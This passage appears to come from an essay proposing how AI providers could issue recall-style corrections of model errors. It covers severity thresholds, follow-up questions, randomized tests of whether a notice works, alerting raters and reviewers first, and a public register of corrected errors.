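The service would also need a threshold of severity, as recalls have. A sensible threshold would consider the harm someone could suffer by acting on the answer, how many people received the error, and how much else they are likely to infer from it. Judging by harm alone would put a wrong drug dose at the top but miss errors like the false definition of a p-value, which endangers nobody directly, though it affects how the person understands every trial report they read afterwards. The threshold would leave out wrong dates and other errors that lead to little else.

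Above the threshold, users should get a full refutation of the specific claim. Because the effect of a correction fades, they should get a second message about a week later, preferably a question they have to answer, such as what p = 0.40 shows about a drug.

The answers would also show whether the correction worked. The provider could first send the notice to a randomly chosen half of the affected users, then ask both halves the question a week later, before notifying the rest. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure the notice's effect. If 60 per cent of people without the notice misread the p-value, compared with 40 per cent of those with it, about 100 replies from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. People who reply may be more attentive than those who don't, so the provider should also report the response rate. For a dangerous error, such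 as a wrong dose, it should notify everyone at once and skip the comparison.

Overseers should hear about a model's mistake first, because their mistaken beliefs can affect the answers other people receive. They are also easier to reach than the public. A developer can contact its paid raters through the companies that recruit them, test them on the point in question, and set aside their earlier ratings of similar answers until it has checked those ratings. Employers could do the same for staff who review AI output, and recheck the work those staff approved while the model was making the error.

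To help correct copies of an error, a provider could publish each serious error and its correction in a machine-readable register. Other developers could test their own models against the entries, and word processors or coding tools could warn people whose files contain the false claim, much as Zotero warns researchers about retracted papers. The register would not reach the student who only remembers the definition, and it would help with code or notes only if somebody reopened them.
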